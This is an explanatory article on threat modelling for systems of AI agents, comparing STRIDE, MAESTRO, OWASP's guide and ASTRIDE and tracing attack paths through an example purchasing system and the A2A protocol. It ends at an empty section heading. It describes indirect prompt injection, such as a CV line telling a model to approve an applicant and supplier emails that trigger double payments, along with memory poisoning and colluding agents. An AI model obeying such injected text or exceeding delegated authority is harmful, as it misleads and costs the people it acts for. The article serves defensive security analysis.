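# Threat modelling for interactions between AI agents, data stores and policy engines

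## Agents, data stores, policy engines and the threats between them

Threat modelling is the structured search for what can go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would stop it. Engineers ideally do it before a system goes into use, because a flaw is cheaper to remove from a design than from a running product. Microsoft made the practice a core part of its work after early struggles with product security, according to the textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

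Systems of AI agents are a newer subject for threat modelling. An agent is a program that uses a language model, software that generates text by prediction, to choose and carry out actions. It may call a tool, which is ordinary software such as a calculator or a database search, or send a message to another agent. Unlike a conventional program, which follows the steps its programmer wrote, an agent works out its steps from the text it is given, so anyone who can add to that text has some chance of changing what the agent does next. When several agents pass work to one another, share data and ask a separate component for permission to act, much of the risk lies in these exchanges.

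### What a threat model contains

A finished threat model consists of a diagram of the system, a list of threats, a countermeasure for each threat the team decides to treat, and a check that the countermeasures work. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has the team start by writing down what the system is for, who uses it and which assets it holds. An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as money, passwords or customers' trust.

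Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows people, programs and data stores as shapes and the data moving between them as arrows. It leaves out details that do not affect security. Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with its data type and protocol. The team then draws trust boundaries across the arrows, often as dashed red lines, to mark where data or requests should not be trusted without a check. A familiar example is the boundary between the public internet and a company's private network, but there can also be one between two programs on the same machine. A request that crosses a boundary often needs authentication, which confirms who is asking, and authorisation, which determines whether that party may have what it asks for.

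Microsoft says each entry in the list of threats should identify the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does and what happens to the people and assets affected. Many entries start from an assumption that someone on the team has never questioned. In one of Microsoft's examples, the assumption is that all authenticated users mean well, and the team asks what would happen if one of them did not. A countermeasure that only slows an attacker down or limits the damage is still worth having. The team then tests that the countermeasures work as expected.

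Teams often look for threats using six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*. The first three examples adapt those in MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, and the others adapt those in Microsoft's documentation for its threat modelling software.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
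| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker puts up a fake login page and collects the passwords that visitors type |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A shopper alters a hidden field in a checkout form |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A user deletes data and denies it, and the system has no log of deletions |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | An employee opens a file that nobody gave them access to |
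| Denial of service | Overwhelming a system | A flood of requests makes a web server unavailable |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | An ordinary user obtains an administrator's rights |

The team applies these categories to the interactions in the diagram as well as the shapes. Microsoft considers STRIDE useful for beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole category, but warns that it can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker.

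### Prompt injection

A check at a trust boundary works best when the program behind it can separate the instructions it should follow from the data it should only process. Conventional software such as a database can do this. A database takes commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, the visitor can add commands of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

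Language models offer no equivalent. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single run of text, and uses all of it in the same way to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Nothing in that operation marks the request as an instruction and the CV as material to assess. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something that the system will later read.

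Developers can train a model to give priority to genuine instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan incoming text for likely attacks. David C accepts that such measures lower the risk but, based on how language models work, sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with considerable authority that somebody with less authority induces to act on their behalf.

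Designers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary code to limit what a fooled agent can do. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

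### Three kinds of interaction

Applying such a rule requires knowing who made each request. A principal is any party, such as a user, agent, service or organisation, whose requests a system treats separately. Two agents can be separate principals even if they run on the same language model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, likewise counts participants that others can address separately, regardless of how many models are involved.

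An **agent-to-agent interaction** is any exchange in which one agent discovers, messages, instructs or delegates to another. Delegation means handing a task to another agent, with or without the authority to carry it out. A manager who asks an assistant to order a laptop has delegated the task, but may not have authorised the assistant to use the company card. Software can easily fail to separate the task from the authority.

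An **agent-to-data interaction** is any read or write between an agent and a store. Stores here include documents, databases, tool results and agent memory, which is whatever an agent saves from one task for use in a later one. Agents can influence one another through a store without exchanging messages, if one writes what another will read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes changes to a shared environment in its definition of how agents interact.

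Two protocols carry much of this traffic. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a scheme in which the owner of a data source puts an MCP server in front of it, and applications that support the protocol can connect to that server. Earlier versions opened a session before sending requests, but in the version announced on the project's blog in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is self-contained and includes the client's identity and capabilities.

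The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, address and authentication requirements, and a client agent sends it a task and follows the task's progress. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client sees only the card and the state of the task, not the other agent's tools, memory or model.

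A single job can use both MCP and A2A. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes an imaginary car repair shop where a mechanic agent looks up a repair procedure through MCP and asks a parts supplier's agent about stock through A2A.

An **agent-to-policy interaction** is any exchange in which an agent submits a proposed action to rules that allow, refuse or modify it. The policy engine decides whether the action is allowed, and the enforcement point intercepts the action and carries out that decision. The enforcement point is like a door guard who phones an office to check whether a visitor is on the list, and the policy engine is like the office. The US standards body NIST defines both components similarly for access control in general. In its definition, the policy engine decides using the organisation's policy and information from supporting components. This matters for agents because the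 engine's decisions depend on that information being up to date.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this arrangement for agents. A gateway intercepts the requests that agents send through it, and a policy engine checks each one against written rules before the agent gets access to the tool. The rules are deterministic, so the same request with the same facts always gets the same answer. David C recommends putting this sort of safeguard around a model.

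### Why checking each part is not enough

Suppose a travel company runs three agents. A research agent reads hotel websites, a planning agent draws up itineraries, and a booking agent holds the company's payment card. An attacker has edited one hotel's page so that it lists the attacker's account for deposits. The research agent summarises the page accurately. The planning agent receives the summary in a well-formed message from the genuine research agent and adds the deposit to an itinerary. The itinerary comes from the genuine planning agent and the amount is within the booking agent's limit, so the booking agent pays the attacker.

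Every check in that story passes, but provenance has been lost, meaning the record of where a piece of data or an instruction came from and what has happened to it since. By the time of the payment, nothing in the itinerary shows that the account number came from a web page. Yang and colleagues describe how a series of individually valid exchanges can still become unsafe if a summary, a translation, an update to shared state or a delegation drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. They therefore study the complete execution, from the attacker's starting position through the interactions to the eventual failure. An attack path is the sequence of interactions that carries an attacker's influence from its entry to the harm.

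Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, criticise developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact, and warn that errors that are tolerable in one system could compound across a network. It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they aim to anticipate threats that the structure of these systems permits but that few people have yet observed.

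Analysts may also blame interaction for too much. Yang and colleagues point out that a failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with there being several agents. They propose removing the interaction, where that comparison makes sense, and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or vanishes. If the travel company's booking agent had read the hotel page itself and paid the same wrong account, the weakness would lie in the booking agent, and the other two would only have passed the information along. Some failures, such as collusion, do not allow this comparison because they need at least two parties.

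A cascade is the spread of an error or compromise from one agent to others through their interactions. The blast radius of a compromised component is everything it can reach, directly or through other components. The research agent doesn't hold the payment card, but the card is within its blast radius because the agent can reach it indirectly. An exposure window is the time during which the system would still allow an action it should refuse. If the travel company blacklists a hotel at noon, but the booking agent keeps using a copy of the list from that morning until six, the exposure window is six hours.

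### The purchasing system

The example from here on is a company's purchasing system, in which two agents handle the dealings with suppliers.

The intake agent reads emails from suppliers. It consults a pricing agent belonging to an outside company and writes to a shared store that holds the supplier records and the agents' memory. It then hands tasks to the payment agent, which reads the store and queries a policy engine about each payment before making it. The policy engine reads the supplier's status from the same store.

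| From | To | What passes | Kind of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' emails | Intake agent | Text from suppliers | Agent-to-data |
| Intake agent | Outside pricing agent | A question about prices, then an answer | Agent-to-agent |
| Intake agent | Shared store | Supplier records and agent memory | Agent-to-data |
| Intake agent | Payment agent | A task | Agent-to-agent |
| Shared store | Payment agent | Supplier records and agent memory | Agent-to-data |
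| Payment agent | Policy engine | A proposed payment, then a decision | Agent-to-policy |
| Shared store | Policy engine | Supplier status | A lookup by the policy engine, with no agent involved |

The company runs the store, the policy engine and both of its agents. It does not control the pricing agent or what suppliers write in their emails.

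## Methods for listing threats, and how much they cover

The purchasing system has seven flows, and the company next has to work out what could go wrong with each. With some methods, the analyst goes through the diagram one exchange at a time. With others, the analyst works through the layers of technology under the agents, or starts from an attacker and follows the routes open to them. An analyst using one method can easily miss a weakness that another method would make obvious.

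### STRIDE per interaction

Analysts can apply STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, in two ways. In STRIDE per element, they look at each person, program, data store and flow separately, using a chart that shows which threat categories apply to each type of element. In STRIDE per interaction, they take one exchange at a time and apply the categories to the sender, the receiver and the flow between them.

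The analyst starts from a data-flow diagram that marks trust boundaries, then goes through the six categories for each exchange. For each threat, the analyst records the exchange, the category, how the attack would happen and what assumptions it relies on. The resulting list is sorted by exchange.

This suits agents because their role changes from one exchange to the next. The intake agent receives untrusted text when it reads an email, but it is a trusted sender when it gives the payment agent a task. An analyst who considers the intake agent only once, as a single shape on the diagram, can easily miss this change.

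There is little evidence that STRIDE per interaction finds more threats than STRIDE per element. Its documentation describes it as "too complex to use without a reference chart handy", which might suggest that beginners should avoid it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) tested both versions with 45 master's students, most of them new to threat modelling. The students analysed a home monitoring system in 22 teams, twelve using STRIDE per element and ten using STRIDE per interaction.

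| Average per team | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The differences in precision and speed were not statistically significant. A further test did not establish that the two versions were equivalent, so the experiment does not show which to choose. In the original experiment, with 110 students, the results leaned slightly the other way, with a precision of 0.62 for the per-element version and 0.58 for the per-interaction version. The students had no obvious extra trouble with the version supposedly meant for experts.

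Precision also doesn't measure how many real threats a team missed, which matters most for coverage. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure this either. They report that the original experiment found a significant difference between the versions in recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) says the same experiment found no significant difference. The 2019 paper adds that Microsoft has published no evidence that STRIDE per element is effective.

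In both experiments, students reported fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats in the other four categories, whichever version they used. Mbaka and Tuma suspect that students did not clearly understand how an attacker would carry out such threats. This gap is worrying for agent systems because a confused deputy is a case of elevation of privilege.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

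*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) sets out MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which divides an agent system into seven layers based on the technology that agents run on and lists threats for each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose AI safety working groups Ken Huang co-chairs, published it in February 2025.

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
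|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and one another | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers, including agents that do security work | An attacker feeds a security agent false data so that it misidentifies threats |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker alters monitoring data to hide an incident |
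| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agents | An attacker uses one compromised server to reach others |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores that agents use | An attacker changes stored data |
| 1. Foundation models | The AI models at the core of the agents | An attacker copies a model by querying it many times |

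The analyst first sorts the system's components into these layers and writes down each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. In the purchasing system, the shared store belongs to layer 2 and the outside pricing agent to layer 7. The analyst then goes through Huang's list for each layer, keeps the threats that apply and adapts them to the system. Next, the analyst looks for threats that cross layers. Finally, the analyst estimates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and puts them in place while watching for new threats.

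Huang gives an example of a threat that crosses layers. An attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and gains access to a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data into the agent's store in layer 2, and that data corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1. A different team might own each layer, and each team might miss the whole attack.

This is useful for parts of the system that a data-flow diagram tends to leave out, such as the libraries the company used to build its agents. It is worse at tracing influence from one agent to another. The travel company's three agents all sit in the same layer, so a search for threats that cross layers may miss the false account number that passed between them. Huang does list one threat that spreads between agents, which starts when poisoned data gives one agent the wrong goals. But the procedure gives only general advice for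 tracing that spread, which is to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect the rest.

The Cloud Security Alliance has continued to publish work based on MAESTRO. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* applies MAESTRO's layers to agent-to-agent communication. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that looks for threats in the code of agent systems. The tool's developer wants threat modelling to run as part of the software build and release process, because a written threat model goes out of date so quickly.

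### The OWASP guide

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, already had a list of threats to agents when it took up MAESTRO. It published the list in a document on agentic threats and mitigations, the first in a series from its Agentic Security Initiative. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) then applied the list to systems of several agents.

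MAESTRO's layers show analysts where to look for the threats on OWASP's list. *Overview*, the introduction to an independent playbook based on the guide, describes MAESTRO as a complement to that list. An analyst checks which of OWASP's threats could arise in each layer, then looks for attacks that connect several layers.

The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* lists 15 core threats, starting with memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise. Going through MAESTRO's layers adds 32 more, for a total of 47. If the purchasing company applied the core list to its shared store, it would quickly find that memory poisoning applies, because the intake agent writes what the payment agent later reads. It would still have to work out for itself who could poison the store and what the payment agent would do as a result.

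The guide's worked examples cover an expense reimbursement system, the agent framework ElizaOS, and MCP. The playbook's *Case Studies* describes them as plausible scenarios, not accounts of real incidents, so they cannot show how common the threats are. *Case Studies* also lists the expense system as having a single agent, so that example is a poor test of whether people using the guide would find threats between agents.

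OWASP still offers the guide as version 1.0. It has since published the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of categories. A team could use that list to check for obvious omissions, but it is too general to replace going through the team's own diagram.

### ASTRIDE and automated diagrams

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE categories and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The method is also meant to automate the analysis. The user supplies an image of the system diagram. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each list threats with the affected components, severity and possible countermeasures. A separate language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the three lists and writes a single threat model.

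Bandara and colleagues trained the vision models on part of a set of about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams labelled with their threats. Before training, one model reported only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards, it also reported poisoned context and unsafe tool use, and proposed countermeasures for them. A second model's list grew similarly.

A longer list of threats isn't necessarily better, since some student teams listed more incorrect threats than correct ones. Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they report neither precision nor recall. Their training records also showed signs of overfitting, with the model's error on diagrams it had not trained on reaching up to three times its error on the training diagrams.

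Since the training diagrams and their threats came from an automatic generator, the models may also have learned to miss the kinds of threats that the generator omits. A stronger test would compare ASTRIDE with experienced analysts on real diagrams, counting the genuine threats that each found and missed. Until someone runs such a test, ASTRIDE's output is best treated as suggestions for a human analyst to check.

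### Following an attack path

An analyst can also list attack paths, beginning with the attacker's position. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page. A user-level attacker works through an interface they are allowed to use. A member attacker controls one or more participating agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls a shared component such as a data store or message router.

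Besides an attacker's position, the analyst records what else the attacker can change and how long they can stay, because two attackers who each control an agent may differ in both. The analyst also has to say what the company is trying to protect.

Between the start and the failure, influence crosses one or more of six interfaces. Most of them occur in the purchasing system:

- **Admission:** a supplier's email enters through the intake agent.
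- **Message transfer:** the intake agent sends the payment agent a task.
- **State propagation:** the intake agent saves a supplier record that the payment agent later reads.
- **Authority transfer and action:** the payment agent uses its authority to pay.
- **Collective commitment:** several agents' outputs become one decision, as in a vote. The purchasing system has no such step.
- **Detection and intervention:** a security check, such as the policy engine's, stops an action or lets it through.

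At the end of the path, the analyst looks for seven kinds of failure:

- **Containment:** the attacker's influence escapes the agent or context in which it entered.
- **Independence:** agents that should provide independent evidence turn out to depend on one another.
- **Group decision:** an attacker corrupts a vote, consensus or other joint decision.
- **Goal:** interaction between agents redirects a protected objective beyond what anyone authorised.
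- **Confidentiality:** protected information reaches someone who should not have it.
- **Authorisation:** instructions or delegated authority have effects outside their original purpose or scope.
- **Availability:** an attack on a shared resource degrades the service for other agents.

From the 197 works they reviewed, Yang and colleagues drew eight attack paths that keep recurring. One attack can combine several of them.

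| Attack path | What happens | Typical start | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Inputs that look acceptable separately become harmful when agents combine them | External or user | Group decision, authorisation |
| Propagation and persistence | Malicious influence spreads between agents or survives in stored data | External or member | Containment |
| Routing and role manipulation | An attacker changes where messages go or which agent does which job | Member or infrastructure | Containment, group decision, authorisation |
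| Coordination and manipulation | Malicious agents coordinate in secret or steer a group | Member | Independence, group decision |
| Steering through peers or stored data | Other agents or saved information pull a task away from its objective | Member | Goal |
| Leakage between principals | Information reaches an agent or other party that should not have it | User, member or infrastructure | Confidentiality |
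| Delegation and authority | A series of valid handovers gives the attacker authority nobody meant to grant | External or member | Authorisation |
| Interference with shared resources or controls | An attacker uses a shared component to disrupt other agents | Member or infrastructure | Availability |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Yang and colleagues call it sparse for steering and for interference with shared resources. For interference, they cite only one work as direct evidence, a study of blocking behaviour that spread from agent to agent. Of the 197 works, 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations, and they used the other 82 mostly to point out newer developments. They also caution that attacks which work in a benchmark (a standardised test) may not be common in real systems.

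How far an attack travels along any of these paths depends on how the company set up its system. Yang and colleagues list eight features to record, including which agents can message each other, how long shared data persists, who holds authority and how much a monitor can see. For example, a poisoned memory could do less damage if the payment agent had to discard its memory after every task, even with the same attacker and route into the system.

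### The intake agent's handover to the payment agent

Suppose the intake agent reads an invoice from an approved supplier and sends the payment agent a task to pay it. An analyst using STRIDE per interaction would get a list like this for the handover:

| Category | Threat |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program sends the payment agent a task while posing as the intake agent |
| Tampering | Someone changes the amount while the task is on its way |
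| Repudiation | A payment turns out to be wrong, and no log shows which agent requested it |
| Information disclosure | Someone else on the network reads the supplier's details in the task |
| Denial of service | A flood of tasks stops the payment agent from making real payments on time |
| Elevation of privilege | The intake agent obtains a payment that it has no authority to request |

These threats are all worth dealing with. The company can authenticate the intake agent, protect the message against tampering and eavesdropping, log every task, and limit how many tasks the payment agent accepts at once.

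Now suppose the supplier puts text in its email that the intake agent mistakes for an instruction to pay the invoice twice. The intake agent sends a second task. The task comes from the genuine intake agent, nobody alters the message, the log is complete, and the intake agent is allowed to request payments to this supplier. An analyst who looks only at the handover could check all six categories and find nothing wrong, because the supplier, who has gained authority, is not part of that exchange.

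A complete STRIDE analysis would probably still find half of the problem. A good analyst looking at the earlier exchange, where the email reaches the intake agent, would note that the agent might treat a supplier's text as an instruction. But that entry may look minor because it concerns an agent that reads email. The payment appears elsewhere in the list, and the method doesn't require the analyst to connect the two.

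With the path method, the analyst has to make that connection. Going through the four starting positions gives these routes to a wrong payment:

| Attacker's position | Route | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| External | A supplier's email misleads the intake agent, which passes a task to the payment agent | The supplier gets a payment that the company never agreed to |
| User | None yet, because no user gives either agent instructions in the diagram | None |
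| Member | The outside pricing agent vouches for an inflated price, and the intake agent requests the payment | The company pays too much |
| Infrastructure | Someone who controls the shared store changes a supplier record before the payment agent reads it | The company pays the wrong account |

The email route closely matches an example from Yang and colleagues, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email. It belongs to the delegation and authority path. The table also shows that filtering suppliers' emails would not be enough, because the pricing agent and the shared store could still lead to a wrong payment. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step doesn't protect a system while another route stays open. Checking immediately before payment that the invoice is unpaid would stop a double payment wherever the request came from, but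 it would not stop an inflated price or a changed account.

The path method also has gaps. None of its seven failures corresponds directly to repudiation, so an analyst could trace every route in the table without noticing that the company keeps no record of who requested a payment. An analyst who used the eight recurring paths as a checklist, instead of tracing routes, could also miss the route through the shared store, because none of those paths typically runs from an infrastructure attacker through stored data to an authorisation failure.

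The company would benefit from using both methods. STRIDE per interaction checks each exchange thoroughly and fairly quickly, and tracing paths shows which apparently minor entries can lead to a payment. Tracing takes more work as the system grows, because every new agent or store adds routes. The company could sensibly start with actions that would do real harm, such as payments, and work backwards to everyone who could influence them.

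### How much the lists cover

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) made the broadest comparison of coverage in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scoring 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats. They began with a long technical description of multi-agent systems, then had a generative AI model propose threats to each part and explain why each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. In a first round of review, a professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI removed or revised those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The final list has nine categories, and the researchers scored each framework on every threat using a three-point scale.

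Nguyen and colleagues found the weakest coverage for non-determinism (an agent may behave differently when given the same input twice). Its average score across the 16 frameworks was 1.231, well below their expected minimum of 2. Data leakage was next weakest, at 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest overall, at 65.3%, and for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for development and operation.

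OWASP's 65.3% is not the share of threats it covers. If it were, OWASP would cover a majority of the threats in at least one category, but Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework does. The two results are consistent if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just under the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

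The list of threats is also an uncertain basis for scoring frameworks. It started from an AI model's suggestions, and the catalogue describes some weaknesses more than once. For example, one entry on interface problems includes tools that run invisibly when a user accepts a suggestion, and another entry describes that problem in almost the same words. Dividing the threats differently would change the frameworks' scores. The comparison is better evidence of neglected subjects, such as non-determinism, than of which framework a company should choose.

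Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, looked for gaps in OWASP's guide. They proposed 17 further classes of threat and judged that the guide left out ten and partly covered seven. In one of the missing classes, an agent that checks other agents' work inherits permission to carry out tasks itself. In another, an attacker splits a harmful job between several agents, each of which does a part that looks harmless. A defence can also cause errors, for example when a filter between an agent and a database removes a detail from a query and the database returns the wrong data.

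Some of these gaps depend on how broadly one reads OWASP's existing entries. A checker that inherits the wrong permissions could arguably fall under privilege compromise, already on the core list. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt count it as missing because the guide does not cover inherited roles or unclear access boundaries. Their more specific entry would probably remind analysts to check what an agent has inherited, which a broad label would not. But their count of ten missing classes is a judgement about wording as much as about substance.

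Other proposed threats need no attacker. A task may change slightly each time one agent passes it to the next, until the last agent does something nobody asked for. A planning agent may give instructions so vague that another agent uses a tool incorrectly. These failures can do real damage, but whether they belong in a security threat model depends on its scope. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a protected property or boundary that the analyst has stated.

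### Is STRIDE adequate for agents?

Several supporters of newer methods argue that STRIDE is not enough. Huang accepts it as a starting point but says it doesn't address poisoned training data, agents' unpredictable behaviour or the effects of several agents interacting. The Cloud Security Alliance argues similarly for MAESTRO in its analysis of A2A, and Bandara and colleagues give a similar reason for adding a category in ASTRIDE.

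People who analyse agent protocols still use STRIDE. A2ABreak, a security analysis of the A2A protocol, classifies its findings by STRIDE's six categories. Even MAESTRO covers all six, although Huang spreads them over different layers. His lists include impersonation, data tampering, repudiation, data leakage, denial of service and privilege escalation.

The disagreement is partly about what STRIDE is for. Its categories mostly describe what an attacker achieves, while prompt injection is a way of achieving it. If text in an email makes the intake agent send a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the result is information disclosure. If the text gets an extra invoice paid, the result is elevation of privilege. One attack can therefore belong both to ASTRIDE's extra category, A, and to one of the original six. The original six are mostly adequate for sorting threats that an analyst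 has already found.

The STRIDE categories are less helpful for finding those threats. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to discover it by asking about elevation of privilege, and Mbaka and Tuma's students struggled with that category even in ordinary software. The critics are right that STRIDE needs additional questions for agents, such as whether outside text could act as an instruction and whether the receiver can tell where a request originated. STRIDE per interaction also needs a step that joins separate entries into paths.

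STRIDE suits protocol analysis because protocols specify identities, messages and permissions, which fit its six categories well. The categories are a poorer fit for a planning agent that gradually drifts from its task. The continued use of STRIDE for protocols therefore shows that it remains useful there, but doesn't refute Huang's objection about unpredictable behaviour. There is also no direct evidence that the alternatives find more threats. Neither Huang nor Bandara and colleagues report a trial in which separate teams analysed the same agent system with STRIDE and with the newer method.

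Even a list with excellent coverage proves little about a particular system. A framework covers a threat if its text mentions it, but someone still has to recognise the threat in their own system, choose a countermeasure and test it. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt therefore suggest deliberately delaying or corrupting messages between agents to see whether the system copes. The purchasing company could go through OWASP's core list, confirm that the payment agent has only the permissions it needs, and tick off privilege compromise. But if nobody had traced a supplier's email through to the payment, the company could still pay the invoice twice.

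## Threats between agents

The intake agent's question to the pricing agent is the purchasing system's only exchange with an agent the company does not control. Suppose the intake agent uses A2A to ask whether a supplier's quote for 200 pumps is reasonable. At every stage of the exchange, the receiving agent has to accept something it cannot check.

### The six stages of an exchange

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, divide an A2A exchange into discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination.

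During discovery, the intake agent downloads the pricing agent's card from a standard address on the pricing company's website. A2A has no official directory of agents, as Ghumare points out, so the purchasing company needs another way to find that website. The intake agent's language model reads the description and skills on the card to judge whether the pricing agent suits the job. The software around the model then picks the first address on the card that it can use, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A. All of this information comes from the pricing company, and the intake agent has to trust it.

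During authentication, the pricing agent has to trust the intake agent. The card specifies what credentials a caller needs, such as a secret key, and the intake agent includes them in every request. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the pricing agent to check them each time. This check identifies the customer, but it doesn't establish whether the customer's agent is acting for someone with the authority to make the request. The credentials may also grant too much access. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes agents that authenticate correctly but can still reach far more than their task requires.

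The intake agent starts by sending its question. The pricing agent can reply at once or open a task, which is a record of the job with its own ID. It can also assign the task to a context, which groups related tasks and messages, and use it to remember earlier parts of the conversation. If the question arrives with a context ID, the pricing agent has to trust that the context belongs to the sender.

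While the pricing agent works on the task, the intake agent sees only its progress. The specification calls this "opaque execution" and treats it as a design principle, since companies want to cooperate without revealing how their agents work. The intake agent can't tell whether the pricing agent consulted market data or made up a number.

The pricing agent may interrupt the task to ask for more information or for permission, perhaps to use a paid database. The intake agent has to trust that the request is necessary. If the pricing agent has delegated some of the work, the request may originate from an agent further down the chain. Ghumare explains that a pause for authorisation doesn't authorise anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages.

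The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. "Completed" means only that the pricing agent has marked the task as done, so the price may still be wrong.

### How A2ABreak searches the rules

A2ABreak looks for weaknesses in the A2A version 1.0 specification. Lotfi and colleagues call it the first systematic security analysis of the protocol. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for their benchmark in *A2ASECBENCH*, but they test working systems against attacks, so the two projects mostly complement each other.

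The specification is ordinary prose in which words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY show how binding each rule is. A2ABreak uses language models to extract definitions in one pass, such as the states a task can be in, and rules about behaviour in another, such as what an agent must do when a task ID doesn't exist. The models then merged the two lists and checked every entry against the original text, which left Lotfi and colleagues with 929 statements.

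Only 283 of those statements help describe how an exchange moves from one state to another. The models used them to build a state machine for each of the six stages, then joined the six and removed duplicates. A state machine defines the possible situations (states) and the permitted moves between them (transitions). The finished one has 37 states and 76 transitions. People reviewed the work between steps, because a rule that a model invented early on could corrupt everything built on it.

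The models then search the state machine for weaknesses, such as a sensitive move that requires no permission check. A vulnerability must have three parts: a sequence of permitted moves, a security goal in the specification that the sequence violates, and a missing protection that would have stopped it.

Lotfi and colleagues also ran the method on 14 protocols from an existing benchmark that two of them had helped to create. The benchmark supplies a manually checked state machine for each protocol. The method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, it could also have missed attacks that use them.

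### Why the attacker follows the rules

Lotfi and colleagues assume that everyone, including the attacker, obeys every MUST and SHOULD in the specification and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signed cards. The attacker also has valid credentials. These assumptions isolate flaws in the design, though they seem generous because real attackers break rules. An attack that works under them doesn't depend on a programmer's mistake that could be corrected, so a programmer can implement the specification faithfully and still build a vulnerable system.

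A protection missing from the A2A specification doesn't make every A2A system vulnerable, because the specification leaves most authorisation decisions to whoever builds the agent, and a careful programmer can add a check that it doesn't require. Lotfi and colleagues count a protection as missing even where the specification vaguely leaves it to programmers. Someone who thinks a protocol should mainly define messages could see some of the gaps they report as reasonable flexibility.

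Their view is most convincing for protections that every agent in a chain has to use, such as a record of who made the original request, because one company can't add those alone. The case is weaker for protections that a single server can provide by itself, although a clear rule would still help programmers who would otherwise forget them.

### How many candidates survived

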